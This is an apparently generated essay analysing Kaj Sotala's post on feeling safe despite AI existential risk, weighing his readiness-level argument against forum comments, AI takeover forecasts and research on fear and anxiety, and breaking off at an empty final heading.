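# Kaj Sotala's "Most people should probably feel safe most of the time"

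## The claim that nobody should ever feel safe, and Sotala's answer

Kaj Sotala posted the essay *Most people should probably feel safe most of the time* to the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum on 9 May 2023. In it he argues against an opinion he had sometimes heard in the communities around those forums, that a rational person should never feel safe because nobody ever is. Sotala holds that most people who feel safe are not making a mistake and have no duty to frighten themselves.

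LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalists, a loose community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason better. Rationalists study cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) and try to hold their beliefs as probabilities. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The two groups overlap, and many people in both worry about existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They also often argue about "timelines", their estimates of how soon AI could be capable of causing such a disaster.

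Sotala argues against the opinion that feeling safe is an error of rationality because something bad could always happen. He reports hearing two versions of it. The general version is that harm of any kind can arrive at any moment. The AI version is that AI timelines may be short and everyone may be about to die, so anyone who feels safe has the facts wrong. Nobody can deny the possibility behind the general version, and someone could have made the same argument in any century. A person who expects dangerous AI in eighty years can reject the AI version, because it depends on a forecast. Both versions treat the feeling of safety as if it were a statement, roughly "nothing bad is going to happen to me", which the facts refute.

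Sotala has himself done research on the dangers of AI. On the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on making AI do what people intend, he lists past research for MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded) and for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how advanced technology could cause vast suffering. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), published eight years before the essay, surveyed ways of responding to the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to match people across most intellectual work. Sotala now makes his living as an emotion coach and newsletter writer.

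Sotala's argument does not depend on the danger being far off. In the essay he allows that unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with human ones, might arrive within the next decade or so, and he still thinks most readers may feel safe. His own timelines may partly explain his calm, since he wrote in early 2025 that the slow progress of self-driving cars anchored him to "timelines of decades or more".

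### A therapist's advice, overheard

Sotala gives one concrete case of the AI version, in a footnote. In 2019 Malcolm Ocean was listening to a podcast in which the therapist Esther Perel advised a man whose partner had flashbacks from post-traumatic stress disorder. Perel said the man could tell his partner "you're safe now". Ocean's reaction was "that's not okay". He could not let himself feel safe then, because AI might "eat the world" and his efforts to prevent it fell short. Feeling safe would have to wait until people had solved the problem.

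Perel was talking to someone else about a partner who kept reliving a past danger as if it were present. None of it concerned AI. Ocean still heard an offer of comfort that he had to refuse, and he seems to mix two reasons for refusing it, that the sentence "I'm safe" would be false and that he had not earned it.

In a later comment on the EA Forum, where he posts as MalcolmOcean, he tries to distinguish the panic from a sense of obligation. He describes the panic as a belief about the world: "there is a danger; feeling safe is a lie". He had never much liked the dutiful side of effective altruism, which he read as conditional advice (if you are going to care about the world, do it effectively), but he came to feel the panic anyway. It kept him from feeling safe even in the ways he was safe at that moment, though a bomb or an aneurysm might harm him a moment later. Elsewhere in the same discussion,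 he mentions having to digest "some sense of social obligation", including a fear that effective altruists and other activists would judge him, so the belief was probably not the only cause.

MalcolmOcean says that well-meaning friends had "installed a shard of panic" in his body, so that "I'm safe" would keep feeling false until humanity had come through the arrival of superhuman AI in good shape. He was angry when he realised this, and he needed several phases to undo it. He now thinks that no timeline is short enough for adrenaline to help. Even a person who had to work through the night to prevent something tomorrow would, in his view, do better with calm, steady focus. This is very close to Sotala's own conclusion, although MalcolmOcean had previously lived by the opposite view.

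This is one man's recollection, so it doesn't show how common the experience is, but it makes it hard to call the AI version a straw man.

### "You are not safe. Ever."

In the rationalist essay *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science* (18 May 2008), Yudkowsky told his readers, "You are not safe. Ever." The line means something else in context, but quoted alone it looks like a slogan for the general version of the claim Sotala objects to.

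The essay is about how Yudkowsky lost his trust in the scientific method. At eighteen he believed that if he had an idea, drew a new prediction from it and said he wanted to test it by experiment, he had done everything a careful thinker had to do. He then came up with a theory that he realized at twenty-three was stupid. He also saw that the rules of science would have let him spend ten years testing it, as long as he admitted at the end that he was wrong. Until then, Yudkowsky writes, he had felt "not safe from any particular external threat, but safe on some deeper level". He compares this feeling to the trust of a child who has obeyed all the parents' rules.

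Yudkowsky says he wants to break that trust in the reader, and the slogan comes next. He then lists things that cannot guarantee good reasoning, including science, any set of injunctions a person might satisfy, and "Bayescraft", his word for the skill of reasoning with probability theory. He tells the reader to study cognitive biases, evolutionary and social psychology, and artificial intelligence, and adds that no textbook yet explains how to apply all this to one's own errors. In a postscript, he reports that he found a bad flaw in his draft that affects a conclusion, and that he left it in, just in case anyone thought that taking his advice made them safe. The danger he has in mind throughout is having been a fool, not a physical threat such as being mugged.

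So anyone who quotes the line as a reason to go around afraid has misread it, though the essay's tone makes that misreading easy.

 

Yudkowsky wants readers to feel the lesson emotionally. He distrusts people who say "I could be wrong" without expecting it to happen, and he suspects that nobody does the work of becoming unusually sane "if normality doesn't scare the hell out of you". A reader could easily conclude that good rationalists are frightened, but he also calls nervously seeking reassurance "never a good thing" and admires people who can weigh strange ideas without feeling nervous about their strangeness. He seems to want people to lose their trust but stay calm.

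Breaking someone's trust may not reliably produce that. Robin Hanson, an economist, commented on Yudkowsky's essay that the experience has a "high variance response", with some people becoming more rational while others "fall even deeper into delusion". Peter Turney, who has a doctorate in the philosophy of science, proposed a gentler rule there: "Doubt everything, but one at a time, not all at once."

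### Three things called safety

Part of the trouble is that "safe" can mean three things. A person is safe when harm is in fact unlikely. A person's reasoning would be safe if it could not fail, and Yudkowsky argues that nobody has reasoning like that. A person can also feel safe, which on Sotala's account is what it is like when the brain rates immediate threat as unlikely and frees the body and mind for other tasks, much as a commander lets a military unit stand down.

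Feeling safe and being safe can easily differ. At eighteen, Yudkowsky felt secure in his reasoning even though it was flawed. Ocean faced no immediate threat while listening to a podcast, but could not feel safe. The claim that nobody should ever feel safe is persuasive because it blurs this difference. Harm is always possible and no method of thinking is foolproof, but these facts make feeling safe a mistake only if the feeling amounts to asserting that harm is impossible or that one's judgement cannot fail.

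A reader made a similar point, asking whether people who can tell "assume" from "feel" ever say such things. The reader thought "you should never assume you're totally safe" was useful and correct, but "you should never feel safe" was neither. Sotala answered that the people he had in mind often hadn't made this distinction.

The senses are distinct but not independent. In mid-2025 Sotala read a post that persuaded him he had neglected the possibility of AGI built differently from today's language models, and he wrote that he had let himself be "lulled into a false sense of safety". He was correcting an estimate of danger, but three of the four bullet points in his reaction end in a swear word, so the correction evidently affected his feelings too.

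### Does anyone believe it?

One reader, commenting on *Most people should probably feel safe most of the time*, thought it improbable that people really believed nobody should ever feel safe. If they did, the reader wrote, then "I had severely overestimated the sanity minimum of rationalists". In the reader's view, the objections should occur to a sane person within about fifteen seconds of hearing the claim.

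Sotala guesses in reply that when someone is already anxious, perhaps mildly, and feels that the world is unsafe and that they must stay alert, their mind may take that feeling as an axiom and build arguments to justify it. He thinks some rationalists were drawn to rationality because they were anxious, and here he quotes the opening passage of *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science* rather than the slogan. In that passage, Yudkowsky describes acquaintances who grew up in cults or with a parent who was clinically insane. Yudkowsky says that nobody starts growing as a rationalist until their core emotional trust in the sanity of those around them has broken.

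Sotala summarises this as a suggestion that real dedication to rationality requires trauma, a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. Yudkowsky calls his own Orthodox Jewish upbringing tame compared with his friends' stories, declines to describe his later disillusionment as "a huge emotional convulsion", and says he does not know how much of a trend he has found. The weaker claim still supports most of Sotala's argument, because a community that admires people who are frightened by normality is likely to attract some frightened people.

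Sotala's explanation of the never-safe claim is untested, though, and Ocean's story fits it badly. Sotala thinks the anxiety comes first and the argument follows, but Ocean says his friends gave him the panic along with their view of AI. Both may well happen. Explaining why people believe something does not show that they are wrong, and Sotala does not suggest that it does. He argues against the claim separately.

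It is unclear how many people hold this view. Sotala concedes that he had not spoken to some of the people he had in mind for quite a while, that he might be misremembering them, and that he knew of others only secondhand. A reader on the EA Forum asked what share of effective altruists live in fear, and nobody there gave a figure. A reader on LessWrong agreed that few people would defend constant alarm in the abstract, but added that when they themselves are extremely afraid, advice to calm down can sound like manipulation, or like an attempt to make them more vulnerable to what they fear. Even if the doubter's fifteen seconds are enough to find the objections, a frightened person may still be unable to act on them.

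### Limits of the thesis

Sotala says early on that he disputes only an intellectual argument. Someone can accept that argument and still not feel safe, and changing that takes "different kinds of tools", which the essay doesn't offer. When a reader disliked being told how to feel, he replied that people who do feel safe need not take "a metaphorical hammer" to themselves until they no longer do.

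Telling people they have no duty to feel afraid gives them permission to feel safe, but the title sounds more like an instruction. The essay contains both, since Sotala also writes that his readers would be better off generally feeling safe, unless their circumstances are "actively horrendous". This claim goes further than the first because it says that feeling safe is good for people, and it needs evidence about how fear harms them.

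Sotala makes an exception for people in horrendous situations, where they are in constant danger, such as those living in parts of Ukraine in 2023 or with someone abusive. It may make sense for them to feel unsafe all the time, but he regards the feeling as a sign that something has gone badly wrong, not a state to strive for. He adds that short timelines do not qualify as a horrendous situation.

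A reader who lived about fourteen kilometres from the front line in Donetsk answered him. The reader wrote that life there was stressful, but that most people survive urban battles, and that many neighbours worried even less because people get tired of feeling in danger. The reader thought death from an unaligned superintelligence was much more likely than death from an artillery barrage.

The comment is a useful challenge to Sotala's exception. If the chance of being killed alone determined whether a person should feel unsafe, the reader in Donetsk should fear AI more than the shells, and anyone who shares that forecast should be afraid even in the quietest suburb. Sotala accepts fear of the shells but rejects constant fear of AI, so he needs to distinguish them by something other than the odds of dying. The obvious candidates are how close the danger is and whether alarm helps a person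 escape it, as when someone under shelling runs for a cellar.

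## The argument, premise by premise

In *Most people should probably feel safe most of the time*, Sotala sets out the never-safe claim in three steps:

1. Anyone who feels safe believes that nothing bad is going to happen to them.
2. Something bad can happen at any time, even when nobody expects it. With AI there are reasons to think it fairly probable, and soon.
3. So feeling safe requires a false belief, and a rational person should not feel safe.

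He then turns the argument around:

1. Anyone who feels unsafe believes that things are not going to go well for them.
2. Things can go well, even when nobody expects it. With AI there are reasons to think that fairly probable too.
3. So feeling unsafe requires a false belief, and a rational person should feel safe.

Hardly anyone would accept the reversed argument, because it implies that a person being followed by a stalker should relax. But it has the same form as the original and its second premise is just as true, so the two arguments must share a flaw. The flaw is probably in the first premise, which treats a feeling as an unqualified prediction. A passenger can feel safe on an aeroplane while knowing that aeroplanes sometimes crash. Without the first premise, the arguments show only that good and bad things are both possible, which doesn't imply anything about how anyone should feel.

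A defender of the never-safe claim could reply that the two possibilities aren't equal, because missing a real threat usually does far more harm than a false alarm. The reversal can't refute this. But the defender is now weighing how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be, whereas the original argument relied on the mere possibility of harm. Sotala wants to argue on those terms, and he takes his model for doing so from the US military.

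### Why armies don't stay on full alert

American commanders set their units' readiness on a scale called REDCON, short for readiness condition. At REDCON-1, everyone is alert and in the vehicles, the engines are running, and the unit can move immediately. At REDCON-2, the soldiers stay in the vehicles and at their weapons, but the engines are off and the unit can move within fifteen minutes. At REDCON-3, half the unit works or rests, and the unit can move within thirty minutes. At REDCON-4, one soldier in each platoon mans the radio and the turret weapons, others keep watch from observation posts, and the unit can move within an hour.

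Any unit might have to move at short notice, even one based on the American mainland, which could be called out after a terrorist attack or a natural disaster. The never-safe claim implies that every unit should stay at REDCON-1, the highest level of alert, all the time. None does, because that would tire the soldiers, burn fuel and leave ordinary work undone. A unit at REDCON-1 has also called in the soldiers from its observation posts, so in that respect it is less able to watch its surroundings than a unit at rest.

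The commander therefore has to judge whether a sudden call is likely enough to justify the downsides of waiting for it. Sotala thinks individuals should reason in the same way. People who say that nobody should feel safe presumably want others to act as if they were in danger, which takes up attention, makes it harder to rest and skews what a person notices. One reader gave the example of preppers, who stockpile supplies for the collapse of society. They do well if it collapses, but in most futures they have spent a lot of money and been under a lot of stress over something that never happened.

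This point about drawbacks doesn't depend on Sotala's bolder idea that feeling safe or unsafe simply is the experience of one's own readiness level. That idea is a claim about psychology and needs its own evidence.

### The rule as an inequality

Sotala gives no formula. A reconstruction of his rule might be:

**stay alert only if p × L > c**

Here p is the chance that the threat arrives in a given period, L is the loss that alertness would prevent if the threat arrived, and c is the loss that staying alert for that period causes.

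L is the part of a threat's harm that alertness would prevent, not all of it. We can write L = D × r, where D is the whole harm and r is the share of it that alertness would prevent. If a meteorite would kill someone whether or not they were tense, then r is zero and so is L, however large D is.

The never-safe claim looks only at p, and asks only that it be above zero.

### How far low odds go

Sotala's first objection concerns p. In his account, feeling unsafe implies at least a moderate chance of an immediate physical threat. He admits that "moderate" is fuzzy, and that even a 1% chance of a predator nearby might justify being on guard. But a 1% risk of attack every day would add up to about a 97% chance (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵) of being attacked at least once in a year, and few of his readers live anywhere that dangerous.

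The same arithmetic applies to AI. If a disaster has probability P over n days, and the risk is the same every day, the daily chance is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). A 50% chance of disaster over ten years is about 0.019% a day, or one in 5,300.

By late 2026, forecasters had greatly shortened their AI timelines. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers press on at full speed. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he thinks a takeover is about as likely as not over three years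 unless the AI companies take proactive steps. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) all expect that an AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no deliberate slowdown.

| Event | Forecast | Average chance per day |
|---|---|---|
| AI disaster (illustration) | 50% in ten years | 0.019% |
| AI takeover (Patel) | about 10% in one year | 0.029% |
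| AI takeover without proactive steps (EconoTimes) | about 50% in three years | 0.063% |
| Superintelligence without a slowdown (Patel) | one in three within a year | 0.11% |
| AI able to replace human researchers (Lifland and colleagues) | taken as 50% by the end of 2027 | 0.17% |

Even the highest of these is about a sixth of Sotala's 1%. The two highest are also chances that a kind of AI will arrive, not that it will kill anyone. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) warns that people who argue about timelines often mean different things. He distinguishes the time until a system has certain capabilities, the time until humans can no longer change the outcome, the time until AIs are visibly in charge, and the time until everyone is dead.

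Spreading the risk evenly is a simplification, though. The risk presumably grows as AI gets more capable, so today's risk should be below the daily average and some later day's well above it. If a 50% risk all fell within one month, and people knew which month, the daily risk would be about 2.3%, which is above Sotala's threshold.

A worse problem with relying on daily odds is that dividing a year into days reduces both p and c, since a day of alarm does far less harm than a year of it. The length of the period therefore can't determine whether alarm is worthwhile. If the daily odds are small, a brain that expects an attack today is probably wrong, but guarding against the attack may still be worthwhile.

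Someone with fairly relaxed timelines could accept all of Sotala's arithmetic and still have a reason to be afraid, provided that being afraid did some good. A person with forty years left to live has about 14,600 days. At an AI risk of 0.019% a day, they lose an expected 2.8 days of life for every day that passes. If a day of alarm spoils a tenth of that day, alarm would be worth having even if it removed only 4% of the risk.

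### Nowhere to run and nobody to fight

Sotala's stronger objection is that a high state of readiness doesn't help against some threats, because it prepares the body to escape or fight. He points out that loaded weapons don't help a military unit against an infectious disease, or against a Congress that is considering cutting its funding and disbanding it. Unaligned AI is a similar threat. There is nowhere to flee to and no concrete enemy to defeat, so the body is preparing for something it can't do.

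In the inequality, r is then close to zero, and so is L. Raising p from 0.019% to 0.17%, or to 2.3%, makes almost no difference because p multiplies a number close to zero. This is why Sotala can say that short timelines don't count as a horrendous situation. Forecasts that would undermine an argument that relies on low odds don't undermine his, so it has aged better than its wording, which has unaligned AI arriving "within the next decade or so".

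Even an r "close to zero" may matter to the effective altruists he is addressing, because they care about everyone's survival and, if D covers eight billion people, a tiny reduction in the danger can still be important. On the same figures, alarm that removed one part in a billion of the danger to everyone would save about twenty-two expected days of life for each day of alarm, in exchange for a tenth of a day. An altruist could stay frightened on those terms, and could even feel obliged to.

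Sotala can answer this altruist only if alarm is useless or harmful to the work itself. He does say something like this, since he holds that solving the problem takes clear, calm thinking and the ability to rest. If he is right, r is negative for anyone working on AI safety, and the huge stakes are a reason against alarm, because they multiply the damage it does. Alarm could still be useful for people who don't work on the problem if it pushed them to start. Whether it does is an empirical question, and much of Sotala's case depends on the answer.

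### An alarm with no off switch

Sotala's remaining objection doesn't depend on probabilities. He argues that alarm is meant to get a person somewhere safe, where it can subside. If nowhere counts as safe, as the never-safe claim implies, then nothing the person does can end the alarm, and they are stuck in "a constant anxiety loop".

This works well against the general version of the claim, that harm is possible everywhere and always, but less neatly against someone like Malcolm Ocean, who meant to feel safe once people had solved the problem of AI. His alarm had an end point, but nothing he could do that day or that year would have got him there, so in practice he was in much the same position as someone whose alarm had no end point.

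Fear seems to respond to degrees of safety, but the objection also assumes that places are either safe or unsafe. A cellar is still dangerous during shelling, but it is safer than the street, and that may be enough to slow someone's pulse. A defender of the never-safe claim could therefore keep some useful alarm by grading places from more to less dangerous. This wouldn't help much with AI, because nowhere would be safer in a disaster that kills everyone.

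One reader used the military comparison to explain why the alarm is so hard to switch off from outside. A soldier on REDCON-1 should suspect a trick if an unfamiliar voice on the radio tells him to stand down. Fear has to be similarly hard to switch off, or a predator could end it just by sitting down. The reader wondered whether the fear had a "commanding officer" somewhere who could give the order to stand down. If people are never safe, as the never-safe claim holds, nobody could ever truthfully give that order.

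### Bad roads, explosives and artillery

Another reader asked whether it helps to feel somewhat unsafe while driving, especially on a bad road. One person without a driving licence supposed that it would sharpen a driver's attention. Others disagreed. One wrote that an anxious driver is too quick to assume that something is going wrong, and may overcorrect and cause a crash. Another distinguished anxiety from attentiveness, saying that a driver who has lost traction before knows what to do and does it, while an anxious driver is partly occupied with having no good response.

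If they are right, r can be positive for attention and negative for fear on the same road at the same moment. A real and immediate danger would then not be enough to justify feeling unsafe, even when a person can do something about it. The driver can also slow down or pull over, which gives the alertness a natural end.

A more awkward case came up in an online argument about AI forecasts in late 2026. In the example, someone handling an explosive near you mentions that there is only a 10% chance of dropping it. Anyone in your position would feel in danger and want to act at once, rather than feel 90% safe. The person who offered the example hoped it would give others a gut sense of what modest odds of an AI catastrophe mean.

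The example does show that a 10% chance of disaster is enough to matter. That should trouble anyone who defends feeling safe about AI purely on the grounds that disaster is unlikely, since Christiano's figure for takeover within a year is also about 10%. But the bystander can leave the room, and fear will get them out faster. The same person gave a second example, in which someone puts a termite queen in your house with a 10% chance of starting an infestation. It would again be foolish to do nothing, but the householder needs to call a pest controller, and a racing heart doesn't help with that. AI seems more like the termite case, although it has no equivalent of a pest controller.

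Suppose the reader in Donetsk was right that a superintelligence was more likely to kill them than artillery was. The AI has the larger p, but artillery has a substantial r, because a frightened person may reach cover a few seconds sooner when a shell is coming in. Someone near the front can also leave, which another commenter thought was usually the best thing to do in a war. So the reader could be more afraid of artillery without being inconsistent.

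The same reasoning somewhat weakens Sotala's exception for people in constant danger, because alarm still has downsides near a front line. Between barrages, people there might do better with something like REDCON-4, with somebody listening for the warning while the rest sleep. Constant fear would make sense only if the warning came too late or not at all.

### Neither alarmed nor at ease

If alarm is useless against AI, people shouldn't cultivate it. But that doesn't yet mean they should feel safe, because there may be other ways to feel. Sotala overlooks this in the reversed argument, which goes straight from "feeling unsafe requires a false belief" to "feel safe".

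One reader proposed such a state, a "constructive kind of 'not feeling totally safe'". A person in it knows the future is uncertain and that they could lose what they have. They put some effort into making the loss less likely, and cherish what they have in the meantime. The reader was sure this was not high alert but couldn't say what else to call it. Another reader preferred "accepting and mitigating risks" to "feeling safe".

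Somebody in this state might notice things that a more comfortable person would miss. A third reader pointed out that people who buy insurance feel safe, and may learn only after a disaster that the insurer doesn't want to pay. Reading the policy with some suspicion might have helped them, though adrenaline wouldn't have. Sotala agreed with this reader that losing trust in society's competence isn't necessarily bad on balance, but he thought it could lead to harmful patterns of thought.

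Whether the proposal is an objection depends on what Sotala means by "feeling safe". If he means only a low level of readiness, the reader's calm watchfulness is one form of it. A unit at REDCON-4 still posts lookouts, and Sotala himself says that you may feel safe while acknowledging "that you might not be safe". But then his conclusion is milder than his title, and many of the people he disagrees with could accept it. If he means being at ease, with the danger out of mind, he needs a further reason to think that ease is better than calm watchfulness, and the readiness analogy doesn't provide one. He may have noticed this gap, since he told a commenter that clear thinking about risk might require "feeling safe (or at least not feeling unsafe)".

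## What research on fear and anxiety supports

In *Most people should probably feel safe most of the time*, Sotala assumes that feeling unsafe puts the whole body and mind on alert, and that this state suits nearby physical dangers. He draws on a handbook chapter on the evolution of emotions and a review of how the brain handles threats. Both support much of his case, but some of his claims go beyond them.

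### Alone at night

Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions*, describe the mind as a "crowded zoo" of specialised programs that evolved to solve different problems, such as finding food, choosing a mate or getting enough sleep. Some of these programs would interfere with each other if they ran together. For example, sleepiness would be dangerous for someone being stalked by a lion. Cosmides and Tooby argue that emotions are higher-level programs that evolved to prevent such conflicts by switching many other programs on and off together.

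Their example is a person alone at night who notices signs of a possible stalker. The person hears creaks and rustles more clearly and needs less evidence than usual to react, so they catch more real threats but also have more false alarms. Hunger, thirst and pain fade. A hallway closet or the branches of a tree start to look like hiding places, and the person tries to remember things such as whether an enemy looked furtive at their last meeting. Blood leaves the digestive tract and adrenaline spikes. The heart speeds up or slows down, depending on whether the situation calls for running or keeping still. If the ambush happens, it may change the person for life, as in post-traumatic stress disorder.

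Nobody could work or rest properly in this condition, so the example supports Sotala's comparison with a military unit on full alert. It is a poorer fit for people who worry about AI. Cosmides and Tooby write that in the stalked person "worries about yesterday and tomorrow temporarily vanish", whereas someone lying awake over AI timelines is mostly worrying about tomorrow. Psychologists often distinguish verbal worry about the future from bodily arousal, and a person can have much more of one than the other. Sotala's argument is mostly about arousal, so evidence that arousal is harmful doesn't necessarily show that worry is harmful too.

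Sotala's claim that feeling unsafe is the experience of one's readiness level is his own. Cosmides and Tooby define fear by how the programs are set, whether or not the person feels anything, because people often act afraid while denying that they are. They also suspect that the word "fear" covers several distinct states. According to *The ecology of human fear*, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux wants researchers to separate conscious feelings from defensive reactions altogether. If he is right, people could feel unsafe without their bodies being on full alert, and the feeling might do less harm than Sotala thinks.

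A single readiness level may also leave out how well a person can handle a threat. *A Decision Architecture for Safety Computations* (2021) proposes that the brain judges safety partly by the threat and partly by the person's own experience, strategies and ability to control the situation. This hypothesis would fit the case of Malcolm Ocean, who couldn't feel safe while listening to a podcast, partly because he thought he wasn't doing enough about AI.

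### How near the predator is

Sotala cites *Neural computations of threat*, a 2020 review by Levy and Schiller that describes the threat imminence continuum. In this model, an animal's defences change as a predator gets closer in space and time. *Investigation of human defence responses in a virtual reality environment* traces the idea to Fanselow and Lester in 1988.

| Stage | The predator | The prey |
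|---|---|---|
| Safe | May turn up in the distant future | Has occasional anxiety and imagines future threats |
| Pre-encounter | Is absent but may appear at any moment | Feels anticipatory anxiety, keeps watch and prepares |
| Post-encounter | Is in view but hasn't noticed the prey | Watches closely, freezes to avoid notice and considers escape |
| Circa-strike | Is attacking | Thinks fast about escape, then flees or fights, and may freeze or panic on contact |

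Even the safe stage includes some anxiety, which Levy and Schiller say people can limit by controlling their thoughts and emotions. Someone who sometimes dreads AI but otherwise gets on with life could therefore already be at the safe stage. This supports Sotala's view that feeling safe doesn't require believing that nothing bad will happen.

He then translates the stages into probabilities, but the model ranks threats mainly by how near they are. An animal certain to meet a predator in ten years would still be at the safe stage today. This supports Sotala's case against people who think an AI disaster is probable but distant. It is weaker support against people with very short timelines, who might say they are at the pre-encounter stage because dangerous AI could appear at any moment. Even then, under the model they would keep watch and prepare but have no reason yet to run or fight.

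Applying a model of predators to AI is also Sotala's own step. It is a defensible one, since Levy and Schiller define a threat as any organism, thing or situation likely to damage someone's physical or mental wellbeing. Some evidence suggests that the idea of imminence also applies to threats other than predators. *Exploring the Structure of Human Defensive Responses from Judgments of Threat Scenarios* reports that imminence helped to organise people's chosen responses to both physical and psychological threats, though people tended to avoid the more dangerous physical threats and approach the more dangerous psychological ones. The participants were judging imagined scenes, and AI isn't clearly either kind of threat, but the results suggest that running away isn't everyone's default response to danger.

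The model also partly supports Sotala's case for staying calm. When a threat is distant, an animal has time to imagine different actions and their consequences. As the threat closes in, brain activity shifts from the prefrontal cortex towards the midbrain, and quick reflexes take over. *Space, Time, and Fear* adds that animals can use safe periods to prepare to react well later. Levy and Schiller cite an experiment in which people's tendency to anxiety affected their decisions about escaping a virtual predator only when it was distant. If this also applies to the threat from AI, anxiety would affect people most while they still have time to plan.

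### The smoke detector principle

The strongest challenge to Sotala from this literature comes from the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) argues that the body's defences, such as anxiety, coughing and vomiting, work like smoke detectors and often go off when there is no danger. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when someone burns the toast because they could die if it missed a real fire.

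Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories, and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If fleeing gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 flights are false alarms, even though the animal is behaving normally. Nesse's earlier paper *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* uses figures of 300 and 300,000 calories, which give a threshold of 0.1% and 999 false alarms in every thousand flights.

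This undermines part of Sotala's argument. He says that people who constantly feel unsafe in a fairly safe place must be miscalculating the probabilities, at least subconsciously. On Nesse's account, they could have the probabilities right and still be alarmed because the possible loss is so large. Sotala allows that a 1% chance of a predator might justify being on guard, but a much smaller chance could too. Suppose an alarm spoiled a tenth of each day but gave complete protection against a death that would take forty years of life. It would be worthwhile even if the daily chance of that death were about one in 146,000.

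The comparison with AI fails because the defence doesn't give complete protection. Nesse notes that when a defence only reduces the harm, its benefit is the reduction, and Sotala's argument about fleeing and fighting implies that this reduction is close to zero for AI. The response also has to take little time and effort. Running from a noise takes a minute, whereas under the never-safe claim people would have to stay alarmed for years.

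Nesse uses parking rules to show how small costs add up. Many towns forbid parking beside fire hydrants, although the chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a particular day is below one in 100,000. He suspects these towns would be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department. Likewise, people who stopped being constantly alarmed could put the attention they saved into reducing the danger.

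One false alarm can also make another more likely, because people who have had a panic attack often react as though they had met a real danger. Nesse thinks panic disorder may develop in this way. The review *The evolution of personality disorders* describes how an overactive alarm system wastes energy, gets in the way of other activities and eventually damages the body.

None of this means that people's present level of fear is right. Marks and Nesse (1994), in *Fear and Fitness*, argue that evolution left humans with too much fear of ancient dangers such as snakes and too little of new ones. AI is a very new danger, so a person's calm about it is poor evidence that it is safe. Sotala can accept this, since he defends feeling safe without claiming that AI is safe.

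### Does anxiety make people think worse?

Sotala also says the AI problem calls for clear, calm thinking. Psychologists have tested part of this claim by studying working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and update it while using it.

*The Relationship of Anxiety and Stress With Working Memory Performance* (Lukasik, Waris and colleagues, 2019) reports that Moran's meta-analysis of 177 samples found worse working memory in more anxious people. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.334), equivalent to a correlation of roughly −0.16, so anxiety accounts for less than 3% of the variation in working memory between people. The studies were correlational, and poor thinking can also make people anxious.

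Lukasik and colleagues gave ten memory tests to 503 American adults with no more than mild symptoms of depression. Anxiety had correlations of −0.08 with verbal memory, −0.13 with memory for positions and patterns, and −0.06 with the n-back, a task in which people judge whether each item matches the one a set number of items earlier. Only the correlation with memory for positions and patterns was statistically significant. Everyday anxiety seems to make little difference to performance on these tests.

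Thinking skills more broadly have a similarly weak link to depression and anxiety. *Perseverative Negative Thinking, Self-Control, and Executive Functioning in Symptoms of Depression* (Lopez, Lohmann and colleagues, 2025) combined 239 samples totaling 50,987 people. Executive functioning, which includes controlling attention and switching between tasks, had a correlation of −0.07 with symptoms of depression and anxiety, and the same correlation with worry and brooding.

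People who were made strongly anxious, however, did worse on memory tests in *Verbal and Visuospatial Working Memory Performance During the CO2 Challenge* (Dunger, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). Thirty healthy young adults breathed air with 7.5% carbon dioxide for twenty minutes, which reliably makes people anxious, and breathed ordinary air in another session, with the order randomized. With the carbon dioxide, their hearts beat faster and they felt much more anxious. Their total scores fell by about 15% on a test of remembering positions and 12% on a test of remembering digits, and they said the tasks took more effort. They repeated digits in the order they heard them about as well as when breathing ordinary air, but they did worse at repeating them backwards.

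Because each person took part in both conditions, this is much better evidence of cause than a correlation. But twenty-eight of the thirty guessed correctly which session was which, and five other people dropped out after breathing the carbon dioxide. The gas also has physical effects, which might have disturbed people's thinking independently of the anxiety.

Results vary with the source of the anxiety. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, a 2013 review, found that people expecting electric shocks had trouble with tasks such as the n-back but remembered strings of digits as well as usual. *Beginning of the Pandemic*, from 2020, may be the study closest to Sotala's subject, since COVID-19 was a large, real threat that most people could do little to stop. Anxiety about it predicted worse n-back scores but made no significant difference on three other kinds of memory task.

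Memory tests don't measure judgement, and more anxious people don't always make worse choices. *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?* (2024) found that people who felt more anxious made somewhat better decisions when they didn't know the odds (r = 0.286). Most of the study's other correlations weren't significant, so this one may be due to chance. Lukasik and colleagues also mention a long-standing theory that moderate stress improves performance while very low or very high stress harms it.

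Sotala is therefore probably right that an alarmed researcher would work worse. The evidence that worry alone harms work is much weaker, which matters because the altruist who stays frightened for everyone's sake may be worried rather than alarmed. If worry barely affects the quality of the work, it could still be worthwhile by getting the person to do the work at all.

The memory experiments can't show whether it does, because the researchers had already given people something to do. Some evidence suggests that fear is useful in ordinary life. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites studies in which people with unusually low anxiety had worse long-term survival than those in the middle, partly because more of them died in accidents as young adults. It doesn't follow that fear would move anyone to work on AI safety. A nervous person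 can avoid many accidents by driving more slowly or staying off a roof, but it is much less obvious what a person frightened of AI should do.

### Is constant fear a disorder?

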